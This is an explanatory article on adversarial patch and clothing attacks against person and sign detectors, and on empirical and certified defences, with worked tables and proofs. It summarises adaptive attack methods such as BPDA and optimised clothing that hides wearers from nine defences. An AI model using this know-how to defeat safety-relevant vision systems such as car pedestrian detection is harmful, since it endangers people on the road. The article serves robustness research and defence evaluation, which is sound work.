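A generative model learns to produce images like those in its training data. If it redraws a photograph, it should reproduce the pavement and sky well but do worse on a pattern unlike anything in that data. A defence can treat poorly redrawn areas as suspicious and remove them before the image reaches the detector. DIFFender and NutNet both use generative models to look for regions that differ from normal image data. DIFFender uses a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise in many steps.

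A model of ordinary images can, in principle, flag a patch that nobody has seen before, but only if the patch looks unnatural. A patch made by another generative model may look natural enough to go undetected. The defence may also remove harmless things that look strange, such as a poster or a loud shirt.

In Zheng and colleagues' tests, NutNet did best overall, raising the mean AP for people from 31% to 77%. Against the naturalistic patch that SAC missed, NutNet raised AP from 73% to 81%, while DIFFender lowered it to 68%. NutNet also had the lowest ASR of all the defences, even though NAPGuard was much better at outlining the patches. Destroying part of a pattern may be enough to stop it working, so a defence may not need an exact outline.

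### Training on attacks

Adversarial training means training a model on attacks generated against it during training. Its objective is

min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of L(f(x + δ; θ), y) ].

Here f is the model and θ its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. x is a training image, y is the correct answer, and δ is the attacker's change. S is the set of changes the attacker may make, such as any colours within a square patch. The loss L is a number that rises as the model's answers get worse, and E is the average over the training images. Training alternates between two steps:

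1. **Inner attack.** With the weights fixed, the trainer looks for the change that raises the loss most. For a patch, this means adjusting the colours along the gradient in many small steps.
2. **Outer update.** With the patch fixed, the trainer adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the attacked image.

The trainer then attacks the updated model on new images, because a patch made for the old weights may no longer be the most damaging.

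The formula calls for the worst change in S, but in practice the model learns only from the changes that the inner attack finds. Suppose there are two patches, A and B, and two possible models. The first model has a loss of 0.4 on patch A and 2.0 on patch B, while the second has 0.7 and 0.8. A trainer whose attack finds only patch A will choose the first model, although the second has a much lower worst-case loss. Training also leaves out any attack outside S, such as a patch of a different size or a projected light. Li and Velipasalar (2020) similarly write in *Weighted Average Precision* that adversarial training requires prior knowledge of the possible attacks, and that the resulting robustness is usually too closely tied to the limit on the attacker's changes.

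Training on attacks has helped detectors only modestly. Liu and colleagues trained a Faster R-CNN detector on attacks that took 30 steps each and then tested it with attacks of 200 smaller steps. Mean AP under attack rose from 14% to 19%, but mean AP on clean images fell from 49% to 40%. On photographs of printed patches, the trained detector was fooled slightly more often than the undefended one. Liu and colleagues suggest that these photographs differed too much from the training images.

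Liu and colleagues used the same method to strengthen another defence, SAC, by applying it to the network that finds patches. That network is much smaller than a detector, so attacks on it are quicker to compute. The training also needs no object labels, because the trainer knows where the patch is.

### Checking one view against another

Consistency checks compare two results that should agree. Li and Velipasalar's version runs the YOLOv3 detector twice on each frame of a driving video, once on the original and once on a copy with fewer colour levels. If the detections differ a lot, the original may be adversarial. Detections of small objects can differ between the two versions even in harmless images, so the check gives small boxes less weight. It raises an alarm only if the difference lasts longer than the memory of the car's tracker.

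A tracker is software that follows each object from frame to frame and keeps a record of it for a while after the detector loses it. Suppose it keeps a pedestrian's record for 10 frames. The T-shirt hid its wearer in 57% of frames. If frames were independent, an attack with that success rate would hide the pedestrian throughout a given run of 10 frames only about 0.4% of the time. The real figure would be higher because neighbouring frames are similar. The tracker also has no record of someone the detector has never found, so it offers less protection if the attack works from the moment she comes into view.

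To evade a defence that compares successive frames, an attacker has to maintain the error as the distance, angle and light change. An attacker who wants a car to detect a false pedestrian must also make the pedestrian move and grow in the image as a real one would.

Li and Velipasalar's check also assumes that slightly simplifying the image changes the result of an attack. This may be true of the digitally altered frames they tested, but it is doubtful for physical attacks. Patterns optimised over many views, such as those on Lu and colleagues' stop signs, already resist simple image cleaning, so the original and simplified frames may produce the same wrong result.

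A system can also compare different sensors, such as a camera and a lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses. A printed pattern changes the colour of a shirt but not the shape of the person wearing it, so the lidar still detects something solid where the camera detects nobody. The attacker then has to fool both sensors about the same place at the same time. The defender needs a rule for what to do when the sensors disagree. A car that braked at every disagreement would stop for sensor faults, and an attacker could stop it by fooling only one sensor.

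### What the defences cost

Defences differ widely in running time. In Zheng and colleagues' tests, SAC took 44 milliseconds per image, NutNet 71 milliseconds, Jedi 3.4 seconds and DIFFender 12 seconds. A camera recording 30 frames a second produces one every 33 milliseconds, so even SAC would fall slightly behind. A car travelling at 50 kilometres an hour covers about 47 metres while Jedi processes one image. Faster hardware or better code would help, but DIFFender would have to run several hundred times faster to keep up with video.

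Damage to clean images matters because most images contain no attack. In Liu and colleagues' tests, LGS lowered the mean AP on clean images from 49% to 43%, while SAC left it unchanged. Defences that remove suspected patches can also erase objects the detector should find. PAD, which cuts out areas that do not seem to belong in the scene, protected detectors about as well as NutNet on stored images. But Zheng and colleagues found that in photographs of printed patches, PAD tended to mistake people for patches and erase them.

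Of these defences, only adversarial training requires retraining the detector. Liu and colleagues needed about 3,200 processor-hours for it, running ten graphics processors for about 32 hours on each of ten passes through the training images. The whole process has to be repeated for every new version of the detector. Training SAC took about 83 processor-hours, and the same trained network can be put in front of a different detector.

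The times in the table come from Zheng and colleagues, and the figures for training and clean images from Liu and colleagues.

| Defence | Mechanism | Assumption about the attack | Time per image | Other costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LGS | Darkens areas with sharp colour changes | The pattern has sharp changes | 0.8 s | Clean AP falls from 49% to 43% |
| Jedi | Paints over areas of high entropy | The pattern has higher entropy than its surroundings | 3.4 s | Needs clean images to set the threshold |
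| SAC | Blacks out areas that a trained network marks | The patch resembles the training patches | 0.04 s | About 83 processor-hours of training |
| NAPGuard | Finds patches with a trained detector | The patch resembles the training patches, including in size | 0.5 s | Needs labelled examples of patches |
| Feature norm clipping | Caps large activations | The attack relies on a few very large activations | Not tested | A low cap weakens signals from real objects |
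| DIFFender | Finds unnatural areas with a diffusion model | The pattern looks unlike ordinary images | 12 s | Far too slow for live video |
| NutNet | Finds unnatural areas with a generative model | The pattern looks unlike ordinary images | 0.07 s | May remove unusual but harmless objects |
| Adversarial training | Trains the model on attacks against it | Later attacks resemble those in training | No extra step | About 3,200 processor-hours; clean AP falls from 49% to 40% |
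| Comparing frames | Looks for lasting disagreement between detections | The error is brief or changes when the image is simplified | Not tested | Runs the detector twice; the alarm comes after a delay |
| Comparing sensors | Looks for disagreement between sensors | The attacker cannot deceive both in the same way | Not tested | A second sensor and a rule for disagreements |

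## What happens when the attacker knows the defence?

An attacker who knows that a defence darkens sharp edges can look for a pattern without them. He can automate the search by including the defence in his optimisation, so that each step adjusts the pattern to get past both the defence and the detector. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, require the defender to specify the defence completely before such an adaptive attack begins. The attacker may then use everything he knows about how the defence works, limited only by the threat model. If the defender promises protection against patches up to a certain size, for example, the attacker may not use a larger one.

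### Putting the defence inside the attack

Against an undefended detector, the attacker minimises E[s(t(p))], the detector's average score s over random views t of the pattern p. If the defender puts a filter g in front of the detector, the attacker instead minimises

E[s(g(t(p)))].

The attacker simulates a view, applies the filter g and runs the detector to get the score s. He then traces s back through the detector and the filter to find how each colour in the pattern affects it. If the defence changes the detector itself, as adversarial training does, there is no g, and s is the changed detector's score.

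A gradient-based attack on a known defence works only if every step has a usable gradient. Suppose a filter rounds each colour value to the nearest 10. Values of 102 and 103 both become 100, so a tiny change to the pattern has no effect on the score, and the gradient is zero. The attacker cannot tell from it how to change the pattern, even though raising a value from 102 to 106 would change the filter's output to 110.

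Athalye and colleagues got round this with backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). The attacker applies the real rounding when he calculates the score, but when he works backwards to find how to change the image, he pretends that rounding left it unchanged. The resulting direction is slightly wrong, but a rounded image is close to the original, so the errors matter little over many steps. Attackers use the same shortcut to optimise through a real printer and camera. Other filters may need a different stand-in, such as a smooth function that behaves roughly like the real one. The real filter has to stay in the forward calculation. With one defence, using the stand-in in both directions made the attack completely ineffective.

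When a defence makes random choices, a gradient calculated for one choice may be useless for the next. Attackers get around this by averaging over the choices, as they do with changing light and distance. Xie and colleagues proposed a defence that resized each image by a random amount and added a random border. In their strongest test, which used a few fixed combinations of size and border, the classifier Inception v3 still got 32.8% of the images right. They dismissed an attack on many more combinations as computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues averaged over random draws of size and border, and accuracy fell to zero, even though they counted an attack as successful only if the classifier got the image wrong ten times out of ten.

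Other defences process the image in so many steps that the gradient shrinks to nothing or grows out of control as it is calculated back through them. PixelDefend, for example, used a generative model to make each image more like ordinary ones, and reported 46% accuracy under attack. Athalye and colleagues cut this to 9% by using BPDA to skip the generative model when calculating the gradient. DIFFender also relies on a generative model that works in many steps, so the difficulty of computing its gradient would be a poor reason to trust it.

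### From nine defences to thirteen

In all these cases, the first attacks failed because they had no useful gradient to follow, although images that fooled the model still existed. Athalye and colleagues call this effect obfuscated gradients. They examined nine defences from papers accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. The papers claimed, without proof, that these defences could withstand attackers with full knowledge. Seven of the defences relied on obfuscated gradients, and they broke six of those completely and the seventh partially.

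The other two defences used forms of adversarial training. The stronger one still classified 47% of a set of small photographs correctly under attacks that could move each colour value by up to 8 steps. Athalye and colleagues could not reduce its accuracy below what its designers had claimed. That accuracy is still far from safe, since an ordinary model gets about 95% of such photographs right when nobody attacks it.

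Some symptoms reveal obfuscated gradients. For example, a single large step may work better than many small ones, or an attack may fail even when the attacker can change the image without limit. Attacks designed on another model may also beat attacks designed on the defended one. This happened with thermometer encoding, a defence that turns each colour value into a row of ones and zeros (0.66 becomes six ones and four zeros). Its designers combined it with adversarial training and reported 80% accuracy against their own white-box attack, but attacks transferred from another model cut accuracy to 67%. Full knowledge cannot make an attacker weaker, so the white-box attack must have been poor. A better attack reduced accuracy to 30%, below the 47% of adversarial training alone. The designers had trained the model on their own weak attack, and it had not learned to resist a stronger one.

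Researchers responded by testing their defences with adaptive attacks. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) report in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that the share of new defences tested this way rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They picked thirteen recent defences from leading conferences, chosen to cover different ideas, and got past every one. For most, their attacks could reduce accuracy to that of a comparable undefended model. They sent their results to the designers of all thirteen defences, and all but one replied and accepted that the attacks worked.

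Tramèr and colleagues needed no new techniques to break these defences. Their attacks were simpler than those in the original papers, which had often reused an attack that broke an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one. Some papers had also maximised the wrong quantity, so even a perfect search might not have produced a wrong label. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that nobody can automate adaptive attacks, because each defence needs its own. A claim to have tested against adaptive attacks is therefore a weak assurance, since readers have to judge how hard the testers tried, and the testers usually had a reason to want the attack to fail.

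*Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, a paper from May 2026, describes a persistent cycle in which adaptive attacks break new defences. It counts adversarial training among the few defences that withstand them, but notes that the method scales poorly to large models, lowers accuracy on clean images and does not carry over from one threat model to another.

### The filter that seemed to resist

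Most of these defences were meant to stop tiny changes spread over a whole image, but the first patch defences had a similar history. Naseer and colleagues did test their filter, LGS, against BPDA. A patch covering 2% of the image fooled the undefended classifier in 88% of cases and the filtered one in 18%. They called LGS by far the most resistant of the defences they compared.

The attack skipped the LGS filter in the backward pass, which is a bad approximation because LGS darkens a pixel more where the colour changes more sharply. Suppose a pixel has a brightness of 200 and a sharpness of 0.1. At the filter's usual strength of 2.3, it comes out at 200 × (1 − 0.23) = 154. The attacker then raises the brightness to 220, which increases the sharpness to 0.2. An attacker who ignores the filter expects the output to rise by 20, but it falls by 35, to 220 × (1 − 0.46) = 119.

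In *Certified Defenses for Adversarial Patches*, Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2020) instead used the real gradient of the LGS filter. Some parts of LGS, such as the threshold for selecting blocks, have no gradient, but the darkening step alone gave them enough information. They also attacked digital watermarking, an earlier defence that masks areas with an unusually strong influence on the classifier's output. BPDA was sufficient for that attack.

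| Defence and attack | Accuracy, 42 × 42 patch | 52 × 52 patch | 60 × 60 patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| LGS, attack ignores the defence | 78% | 75% | 71% |
| LGS, attack includes the defence | 14% | 5% | 3% |
| Watermarking, attack ignores the defence | 56% | 49% | 45% |
| Watermarking, attack includes the defence | 13% | 8% | 5% |

The 18% from Naseer and colleagues and the 14% here are not directly comparable, because Naseer's attacker had to produce one particular wrong label, while any wrong label counted for Chiang's. But Chiang and colleagues used the same success criterion in every row of the table, and the rows differed only in whether the attacker took the defence into account. They also allowed patches only in the corners of the image, which makes the attack harder.

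### One set of clothes against nine defences

These were digital attacks on classifiers. In October 2025, Zhang and colleagues ran a more realistic test, using printed clothes, a person detector and nine defences.

They first tested larger patches against the detector Faster R-CNN, protected by feature norm clipping. This defence caps large activations and works without assuming a patch size. The standard patch was a square with sides a fifth as long as the diagonal of the box around the person. In a box of 60 by 180 pixels, its sides would be about 38 pixels long and it would cover 13% of the box. The largest patch had sides 1.5 times as long and would cover 30%. All patches had 300 by 300 points, so a larger patch did not give the attacker more points to colour.

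Clipping helped against patches of the standard size. The undefended detector had an average precision (AP) of 37%, while the clipped detector stayed above 53% even against adaptive patches, which were designed to beat it. But the clipped detector's AP fell quickly as the adaptive patches grew, and at 1.5 times the standard size it did no better than the undefended detector. Testing only non-adaptive patches would not have revealed this, because the clipped detector's AP stayed above 60% against larger patches designed on the undefended detector.

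A person holding a board that large would look odd, so Zhang and colleagues turned to clothes. They optimised the texture of a shirt and trousers on a rendered 3D model of a person, as earlier clothing attacks had done. They did not require the result to look like normal clothing, but they kept the usual penalty on sharp colour changes. At each step, they also shifted the texture randomly by up to a tenth of its width and height, because real clothes never sit exactly as they do on a computer model.

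Earlier sections described six of the nine defences: adversarial training, feature norm clipping, LGS, SAC, Jedi and NAPGuard. The others were IDBD, which looks for areas with high entropy and many sharp changes; APE, which finds unusual activations and clips them; and UDF, which adds a specially trained frame around the image. In rendered images, the undefended detector had an AP of 89% with a random texture and 0.03% with the optimised one. No defence kept AP above 6% against the optimised texture, or above 7% on a second detector, FCOS. With SAC, AP was only 48% even with the random texture, perhaps because SAC mistook harmless clothing for a patch.

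Zhang and colleagues then printed four textures and had them made into shirts and trousers. They had designed one against the undefended detector, one against the adversarially trained detector, one against the detector with norm clipping, and one against all three together. Two actors, between 178 and 188 cm tall, wore each set and turned in circles 4 metres from a camera. The attack succeeded in a frame if no box with a confidence above 0.5 matched the person. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) for each combination. I added the last column and the last row.

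| Defence | Clothes made for undefended detector | Made for adversarial training | Made for norm clipping | Made for all three | Highest ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.09% | 67.97% | 78.12% | 96.09% | 96.09% |
| Adversarial training | 5.47% | 76.56% | 7.81% | 64.84% | 76.56% |
| Feature norm clipping | 95.31% | 46.88% | 99.22% | 98.44% | 99.22% |
| LGS | 28.12% | 78.91% | 13.28% | 82.81% | 82.81% |
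| IDBD | 25.00% | 50.78% | 56.25% | 69.53% | 69.53% |
| SAC | 96.09% | 67.97% | 78.12% | 96.09% | 96.09% |
| APE | 92.19% | 65.62% | 75.00% | 94.53% | 94.53% |
| UDF | 72.66% | 71.09% | 33.59% | 81.25% | 81.25% |
| Jedi | 78.91% | 83.59% | 96.88% | 87.50% | 96.88% |
| NAPGuard | 96.09% | 67.97% | 78.12% | 96.09% | 96.09% |
| Lowest ASR | 5.47% | 46.88% | 7.81% | 64.84% | |

Adversarial training protected the detector much better against clothes that were not designed to defeat it (first column) than against clothes that were. Clothes that hid their wearers from the undefended detector in 96.09% of frames worked in only 5.47% against the adversarially trained one. This was despite its training having included no patches or clothes, only changes of up to 4 colour steps spread over the whole image. Clothes designed for the trained detector hid their wearers from it in 76.56% of frames.

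The set made for all three detectors succeeded in at least 64.84% of frames against every defence, including the seven not used in its design. SAC and NAPGuard look for patches, which a whole outfit does not resemble. Their results were the same as with no defence, so they probably found nothing to remove.

At 4 metres, most defences did best when the wearer stood sideways, probably because the camera then saw less of the pattern. From the front, the set made for all three succeeded in more than 80% of frames against every defence. When the wearers faced the camera or had their backs to it, LGS and UDF became much more effective beyond about 6 metres, while the two entropy-based defences, IDBD and Jedi, worked better close up. Averaged over all angles, the clothes became less effective with distance against every defence except Jedi and adversarial training. The adversarially trained detector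 is worse at finding small objects, so it might have missed some distant people in ordinary clothes too. The ASR stayed above 20% against all nine defences at every distance tested.

Results in rendered images poorly predicted which defence would do best on film. Against the set made for all three, Jedi had the highest AP in rendered images, at 17%, but came fifth when the real clothes were filmed. IDBD had an AP below 1% in rendered images but came second on film. Zhang and colleagues attribute Jedi's high AP in rendered images to unrealistic rendering.

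### What moving second is worth

The table can be read as a simple game in which the defender picks a row, the attacker picks a column, and the ASR is in the cell where they meet.

If the attacker learns which defence the defender has chosen, the defender should expect the highest ASR in that defence's row. IDBD is the best choice because its highest ASR, 69.53%, is lower than that of any other defence. If the defender chose adversarial training, the attacker would wear the clothes made to defeat it and succeed in 76.56% of frames.

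If the attacker has to commit first, the defender sees the clothes and picks the defence that works best against them, so the attacker should expect the lowest ASR in his column. His best choice is the set made for all three defences. The defender's best answer is adversarial training, which gives an ASR of 64.84%.

| | Defender commits first | Attacker commits first | Gain from moving second |
|---|---|---|---|
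| All four sets of clothes | 69.53% (IDBD) | 64.84% (set made for all three) | 4.69 points |
| Without the set made for all three | 56.25% (IDBD) | 46.88% (set made for adversarial training) | 9.37 points |

Moving second can never hurt in a game like this, since a player can always ignore the other's move. How much it helps depends on how specialised the choices are. Clothes made for one detector are risky for an attacker who must commit first, because the defender can switch to something they were not made for. The set made for all three removes much of that risk, raising what the attacker can count on when committing first from 46.88% to 64.84% and halving the advantage of moving second.

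The game probably understates that advantage, because it gives the attacker only four outfits. An attacker who knew that the defender had chosen IDBD could design clothes for it. Zhang and colleagues designed clothes individually for only two of the nine defences, adversarial training and norm clipping. They tested the other seven, including IDBD, only on clothes made for something else, so the results may overstate how well those defences work. Adversarial training would have looked far better than IDBD if nobody had attacked it directly. A defender who moves second also has more options than the table includes, such as retraining his detector on photographs of the clothes.

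The sample is also small. Every figure in the table is a multiple of 1/128, which suggests 128 frames per combination, or 64 per wearer. If so, the gap between 69.53% and 64.84% is only six frames, and frames of the same person turning round are not independent. The best choices might change with two other wearers. The paper's abstract gives the ASR against the undefended detector as 96.06% instead of 96.09%, which is probably a mistake, since 123 out of 128 is 96.09%.

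### The defender's reply

A defender can object that real attackers rarely know this much about the defence. An attacker who did not know about the adversarial training would have worn the clothes made for the undefended detector and been detected in about 95% of frames.

Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, argue that tests of a defence should not assume its design is secret. They cite Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography, that a system should stay secure even if everything about its design is public. They allow a defender to keep a small secret if it is easy to replace after a leak and nobody can work it out by querying the system. A new random number for each image qualifies. A detector's weights are a worse secret, since replacing them means retraining the detector and updating every camera that uses it.

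The defender could also keep his choice of defence secret. Suppose that in the game he picks adversarial training 62% of the time and IDBD otherwise, and the attacker knows these odds but not which defence he picked. The attacker's best outfit then succeeds in 66.8% of frames on average, about 3 points less than if the defender had openly committed to IDBD. Secrecy helps only slightly once the attacker has clothes that work against every defence.

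Carlini and colleagues also say, in the defender's favour, that an attack breaks a defence only if it stays within the threat model the defender stated. By that standard, an attack using clothes does not refute a defence claimed to stop only small patches, though it shows that the defence is of little use against someone who wears a whole outfit. That limitation matters more to a buyer than to the person who made the original claim.

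A digital attacker can recompute an image after every update to the defence, but a printed object cannot change, so someone wearing adversarial clothes has to design, print and sew a new set. Clothes designed to defeat norm clipping succeed against it in 99.22% of frames. If the operator switched to adversarial training, the same clothes would succeed in 7.81%. But an operator who does not know about the clothes has little reason to switch. Switching among these nine defences also would not reduce the attack success rate of the set made for all three below 64.84%.

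The defender can also train against a wider range of attacks. In June 2025, four months before the clothes study, members of the same Tsinghua group published *PBCAT* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), a form of adversarial training meant to defend against adversarial clothes as well as patches. *PBCAT* places a patch at random on each object in a training image, divides the patch into smaller squares and keeps the half with the largest gradients, since changes there affect the detector most. It then adds noise over the whole image, faint enough to leave the objects recognisable. Simply training on larger patches had made the detector less robust, perhaps because the patches hid too much of each object. *PBCAT* reuses gradients that training computes anyway, so it takes about as much computation as ordinary training.

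In adaptive tests, PBCAT gave Faster R-CNN an AP of 60.2% against the repeating texture that Hu and colleagues introduced in 2022, 29.7 points more than earlier defences. Against a later camouflage texture, the AP was 56.4%. Both results are far better than the 6% from the older adversarial training in the clothes study, but Zhang and colleagues let their texture in that study take any colours, while the camouflage texture has to look like camouflage. They did not include PBCAT among the nine defences they tested, and attackers have since improved on the camouflage approach. The clothes in *AdvTiles* (Wang, Long and colleagues, 2026) hid their wearers from an ordinary detector in over 90% of frames at most angles. Li and colleagues ran their person-detection tests on stored and synthetic images, so it is still unknown how PBCAT would do against printed clothes designed to beat it.

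## Can a mathematical guarantee stop the cycle?

A certified defence relies on a proof, called a certificate, that no patches within a stated size and number can change the model's output for a given image, whatever their position or colours. Unlike the tests used to support an empirical defence, this proof also covers attacks nobody has tried yet.

Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the model classifies correctly and for which the proof succeeds. An attacker who keeps to the stated limits cannot push accuracy below that figure, even with full knowledge of the model and the defence. Accuracy under the worst possible attack lies between certified accuracy and the accuracy measured under a tested attack, since a better attack might lower the measured figure.

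Certified accuracy can be far lower than the accuracy measured under attack. In *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training*, Saxena, Verma and colleagues (2026) tested the certified defence PatchCleanser on photographs of German traffic signs. Under attack from digital patches covering 2.4% of the image, a standard classifier with this defence got 74.6% of the signs right, but its certified accuracy was only 4.8%. They had designed the patches against the undefended classifier, so an adaptive attack might lower accuracy much further, and the proof only rules out an accuracy below 4.8%.

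Chiang and colleagues proposed the first certified defence against patches in the same 2020 paper that broke the LGS filter. It put limits on how far a patch could shift the signals inside the model, but training it took too much computation for large models and detailed photographs. Later defences used networks in which each internal signal depends on only a small part of the image, so that a patch can corrupt only a few signals. *PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) reports that the best of these networks classified only about 55% of ordinary photographs correctly on ImageNet, a standard test with 1,000 categories, compared with 80% to 90% for undefended models.

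### Masking twice

PatchCleanser works with any image classifier. It covers part of the image with a blank mask and checks whether the label changes. The defender does not know where the patch is, so PatchCleanser uses a set of masks spaced closely enough that at least one must hide the whole patch.

For an image n pixels wide, a patch p pixels wide and a budget of k masks across the image, Xiang and colleagues calculate the distance s between neighbouring masks and the width m of each mask as

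s = ⌈(n − p + 1) / k⌉ and m = p + s − 1,

where the brackets mean rounding up. With this width, a patch that sticks out to the right of one mask can start no earlier than the next mask does, so the next mask hides it.

Suppose the image is a strip of six cells showing a stop sign, the patch covers one cell, and the defender can use only three masks. Then s and m are both 2. Mask A hides cells 1 and 2, B hides 3 and 4, and C hides 5 and 6, so one of them always covers the patch.

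To certify the strip, the defender applies each mask alone and each pair of masks to the clean image: A, B, C, A+B, A+C and B+C. If the classifier outputs "stop" all six times, the strip is certified.

Now an attacker puts a patch in cell 3, which only mask B hides. The table shows the labels the classifier can output for each combination of masks. A question mark means the patch is still visible, so the attacker may be able to choose the label. Using the same mask twice has the same effect as using it once.

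| First mask | Then A | Then B | Then C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | ? | stop | ? |
| B | stop | stop | stop |
| C | ? | stop | ? |

The defence does not know that the patch is under B. It proceeds as follows:

1. It applies each mask on its own. If all the labels agree, it outputs that label.
2. If they disagree, it finds the most common label and looks at each mask that gave a different one. It adds every second mask to that mask in turn. If the label stays the same throughout, it outputs that label.
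3. If no mask passes this test, it outputs the most common label from the first round.

Suppose the attacker gets "yield" under both A and C, making it the most common label, while B gives "stop". Adding A or C to B still gives "stop", so the defence outputs "stop".

The attacker cannot do better with any other choice of labels. If all single masks agree, they agree on "stop", because B always gives "stop". If a mask passes the second round, its label is also "stop", because every row of the table includes a combination with B. The defence falls back on the majority label only if no mask passes the second round. If the majority is wrong, B disagrees with it and goes to the second round. B passes because every entry in its row is "stop", so the defence outputs "stop" instead of the majority label.

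The same proof works for any number of masks, and for a patch in any other cell if the mask that hides it replaces B. The proof does not depend on how the attacker designed the patch, so an adaptive attack cannot bypass it.

The second round is necessary because the label that differs from the others is not always right. The attacker could leave the label under A as "stop" and change only the one under C to "yield". A defence that always chose the differing label would then answer "yield". PatchCleanser adds B to C, which changes the label back to "stop", so it rejects "yield".

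An image without a certificate may still be robust. If the clean strip gave "yield" under A+C, the proof would fail, but perhaps no patch could fool the defence.

### How many images can be certified?

Xiang and colleagues normally used a 6-by-6 grid of masks, which gives 666 single masks and pairs to check per image. On ImageNet, a patch covering 2% of the picture is 32 pixels wide and each mask is 64 pixels wide, so each mask hides four times the area of the patch. The classifier has to recognise the picture with two of these masks over it.

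The table gives their results with a vision transformer, which got 84.8% of the images right without any defence.

| Patches the certificate covers | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One square, 1% of the image | 84.1% | 66.4% |
| One square, 2% | 83.9% | 62.1% |
| One square, 3% | 83.8% | 59.0% |
| One rectangle of any shape, up to 1% | 85.4% | 49.8% |
| Two squares, 1% each | 83.8% | 45.8% |

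The last two rows come from a sample of 500 images, on which certified accuracy for a single square was one or two points higher than in the rows above. The best earlier defence had a clean accuracy of 54.6% and a certified accuracy of 26.0% against a 2% square.

The defence lowered clean accuracy by less than one percentage point for a single square, but it was slow, at 672 milliseconds per image. A version with fewer masks took 79 milliseconds and had a certified accuracy of 44.3% against a square covering 2% of the image.

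PatchCleanser was still a standard point of comparison years later. *PatchDEMUX* (2025), which extends certificates to images with several labels, describes it as the state of the art for single-label images. In *CertMask* (2025), Lyu, Lin and colleagues report a certified accuracy of 75.5% on ImageNet against a square patch covering 2% of the image, with only one round of masking. Their theorems prove that at least k masks cover each possible patch position, but not that the voting rule then picks the right label. If the predictions disagree and one label occurs exactly k times, the rule outputs that label.

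This can fail in the six-cell strip, where exactly one mask hides the patch, so k is 1. An attacker can leave A at "stop" and change C to "yield". "Yield" then occurs exactly once, and the rule outputs it. Without a further proof, 75.5% is not a guaranteed minimum accuracy under attack. A safer figure is the 64.9% that Lyu and colleagues quote for an earlier method, which trains the classifier on masked images.

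Such training matters even more for traffic signs, where a mask can hide the only part that distinguishes two signs. In tests by Saxena and colleagues on a small classifier, a single mask near the border caused errors about 3% of the time, while one over the centre caused them 50% to 59% of the time. None of the 651 speed-limit signs could be certified, since 30, 50 and 80 look the same with the digits covered. Under the tested attack, PatchCleanser lowered the accuracy of their larger classifier from 76.6% to 74.6%.

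They then retrained both classifiers on signs covered by random pairs of the defence's masks, favouring masks near the centre. This raised the larger classifier's certified accuracy from 4.8% to 60.0%, and its accuracy under the tested attack to 85.7%. With the defence in place, accuracy on clean signs fell from 96.1% to 93.7%. The results come from 2,000 images and one training run per classifier.

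### Certificates for images met in use

Certified accuracy is measured on a test set, because checking an image requires a clean copy and the correct label, which a car approaching a sign does not have. Xiang and colleagues therefore present the figure as an estimate of how robust the defence will be in use, without guaranteeing the result for any individual image encountered there.

Checking against the classifier's own answer instead of the right label does not solve this. *MRCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) proves that if a clean image passes this check, the image will always fail it once a patch changes the classifier's answer. One of the masks hides the patch and brings back the original label, which contradicts the classifier's answer on the unmasked image. The paper's defence uses up to four masks at once and can certify some images that already contain a patch. On ImageNet,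 it certified 35.1% of images with a patch 16 pixels wide.

Certified detection is a weaker guarantee that is easier to give. It ensures only that the system will raise an alarm if a patch has changed the answer. Minority Reports, an earlier masking defence of this kind, reached a certified accuracy of 74.3% against a patch covering 2% of the image when Xiang and colleagues tested it on ImageNet. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2025) extends such guarantees to images that the classifier gets wrong even without an attack. An alarm helps if a person can take over, but an attacker can also set it off on purpose.

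### From labels to boxes

A detector may have to find a dozen people in one image, so certifying a single label per image is not enough. DetectorGuard, which Xiang and Mittal presented in 2021, addresses this by running an ordinary detector alongside a patch-resistant classifier that checks each part of the image for objects. If the classifier finds something where the detector has drawn no box, the system raises an alarm. This guarantees that a patch within the limits cannot hide a certified object without setting off the alarm.

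*ObjectSeeker* (2022) describes a defence that tries to recover the hidden object. It draws vertical and horizontal lines across the image and, for each line, blacks out everything on one side and then everything on the other. An ordinary detector then searches each masked image. Some of the masks remove the whole patch, and the defender can choose the set of masks without knowing the patch's size or shape. The detector may find the same object in many of the images, so a final step removes duplicate boxes while preserving the guarantee.

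The certificate again applies to individual objects, so one pedestrian in a photograph may be certified while the one beside her is not. Roughly, a pedestrian is certified if, for every allowed patch position, at least one mask removes the patch and leaves enough of her visible for the detector to find.

Both defences certify only against hiding attacks, not appearing attacks.

### Certified and empirical defences in one test

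Zheng and colleagues compared both certified detectors with nine empirical defences, using one, two or three patches. The table shows YOLOv3's average precision (AP) in detecting people with some of these methods.

| Defence | Type | One patch | Two patches | Three patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 32.2% | 29.8% | 27.1% |
| NutNet | Empirical | 87.4% | 84.0% | 82.1% |
| NAPGuard | Empirical | 87.4% | 85.2% | 83.1% |
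| LGS | Empirical | 78.4% | 74.8% | 72.6% |
| Jedi | Empirical | 68.4% | 64.2% | 62.4% |
| SAC | Empirical | 61.9% | 58.5% | 57.3% |
| ObjectSeeker | Certified | 69.2% | 68.9% | Not reported |
| DetectorGuard | Certified | 68.5% | 68.3% | Not reported |

The best empirical defences did much better than the two certified ones, though two other empirical defences, SAC and Jedi, did slightly worse. Adding a second patch lowered the certified defences' AP by only 0.2 to 0.6 points on YOLOv3 and a second detector, Faster R-CNN, compared with 1.7 to 6.3 points for the empirical defences.

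However, all the patches came from one attack method, T-SEA, which does not target any of these defences. The comparison therefore shows how well the defences handle T-SEA, but it cannot test a guarantee about every possible patch. Testing a guarantee would require the share of people each defence can certify, which is zero for all nine empirical defences because they come with no proof. An operator who expects attackers to copy published patches would do better with NutNet. If the operator expects attackers to study the defence first, NutNet's 87% is no longer a reliable guide, and ObjectSeeker's 69% is not a guaranteed minimum.

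### Do the assumptions hold in the street?

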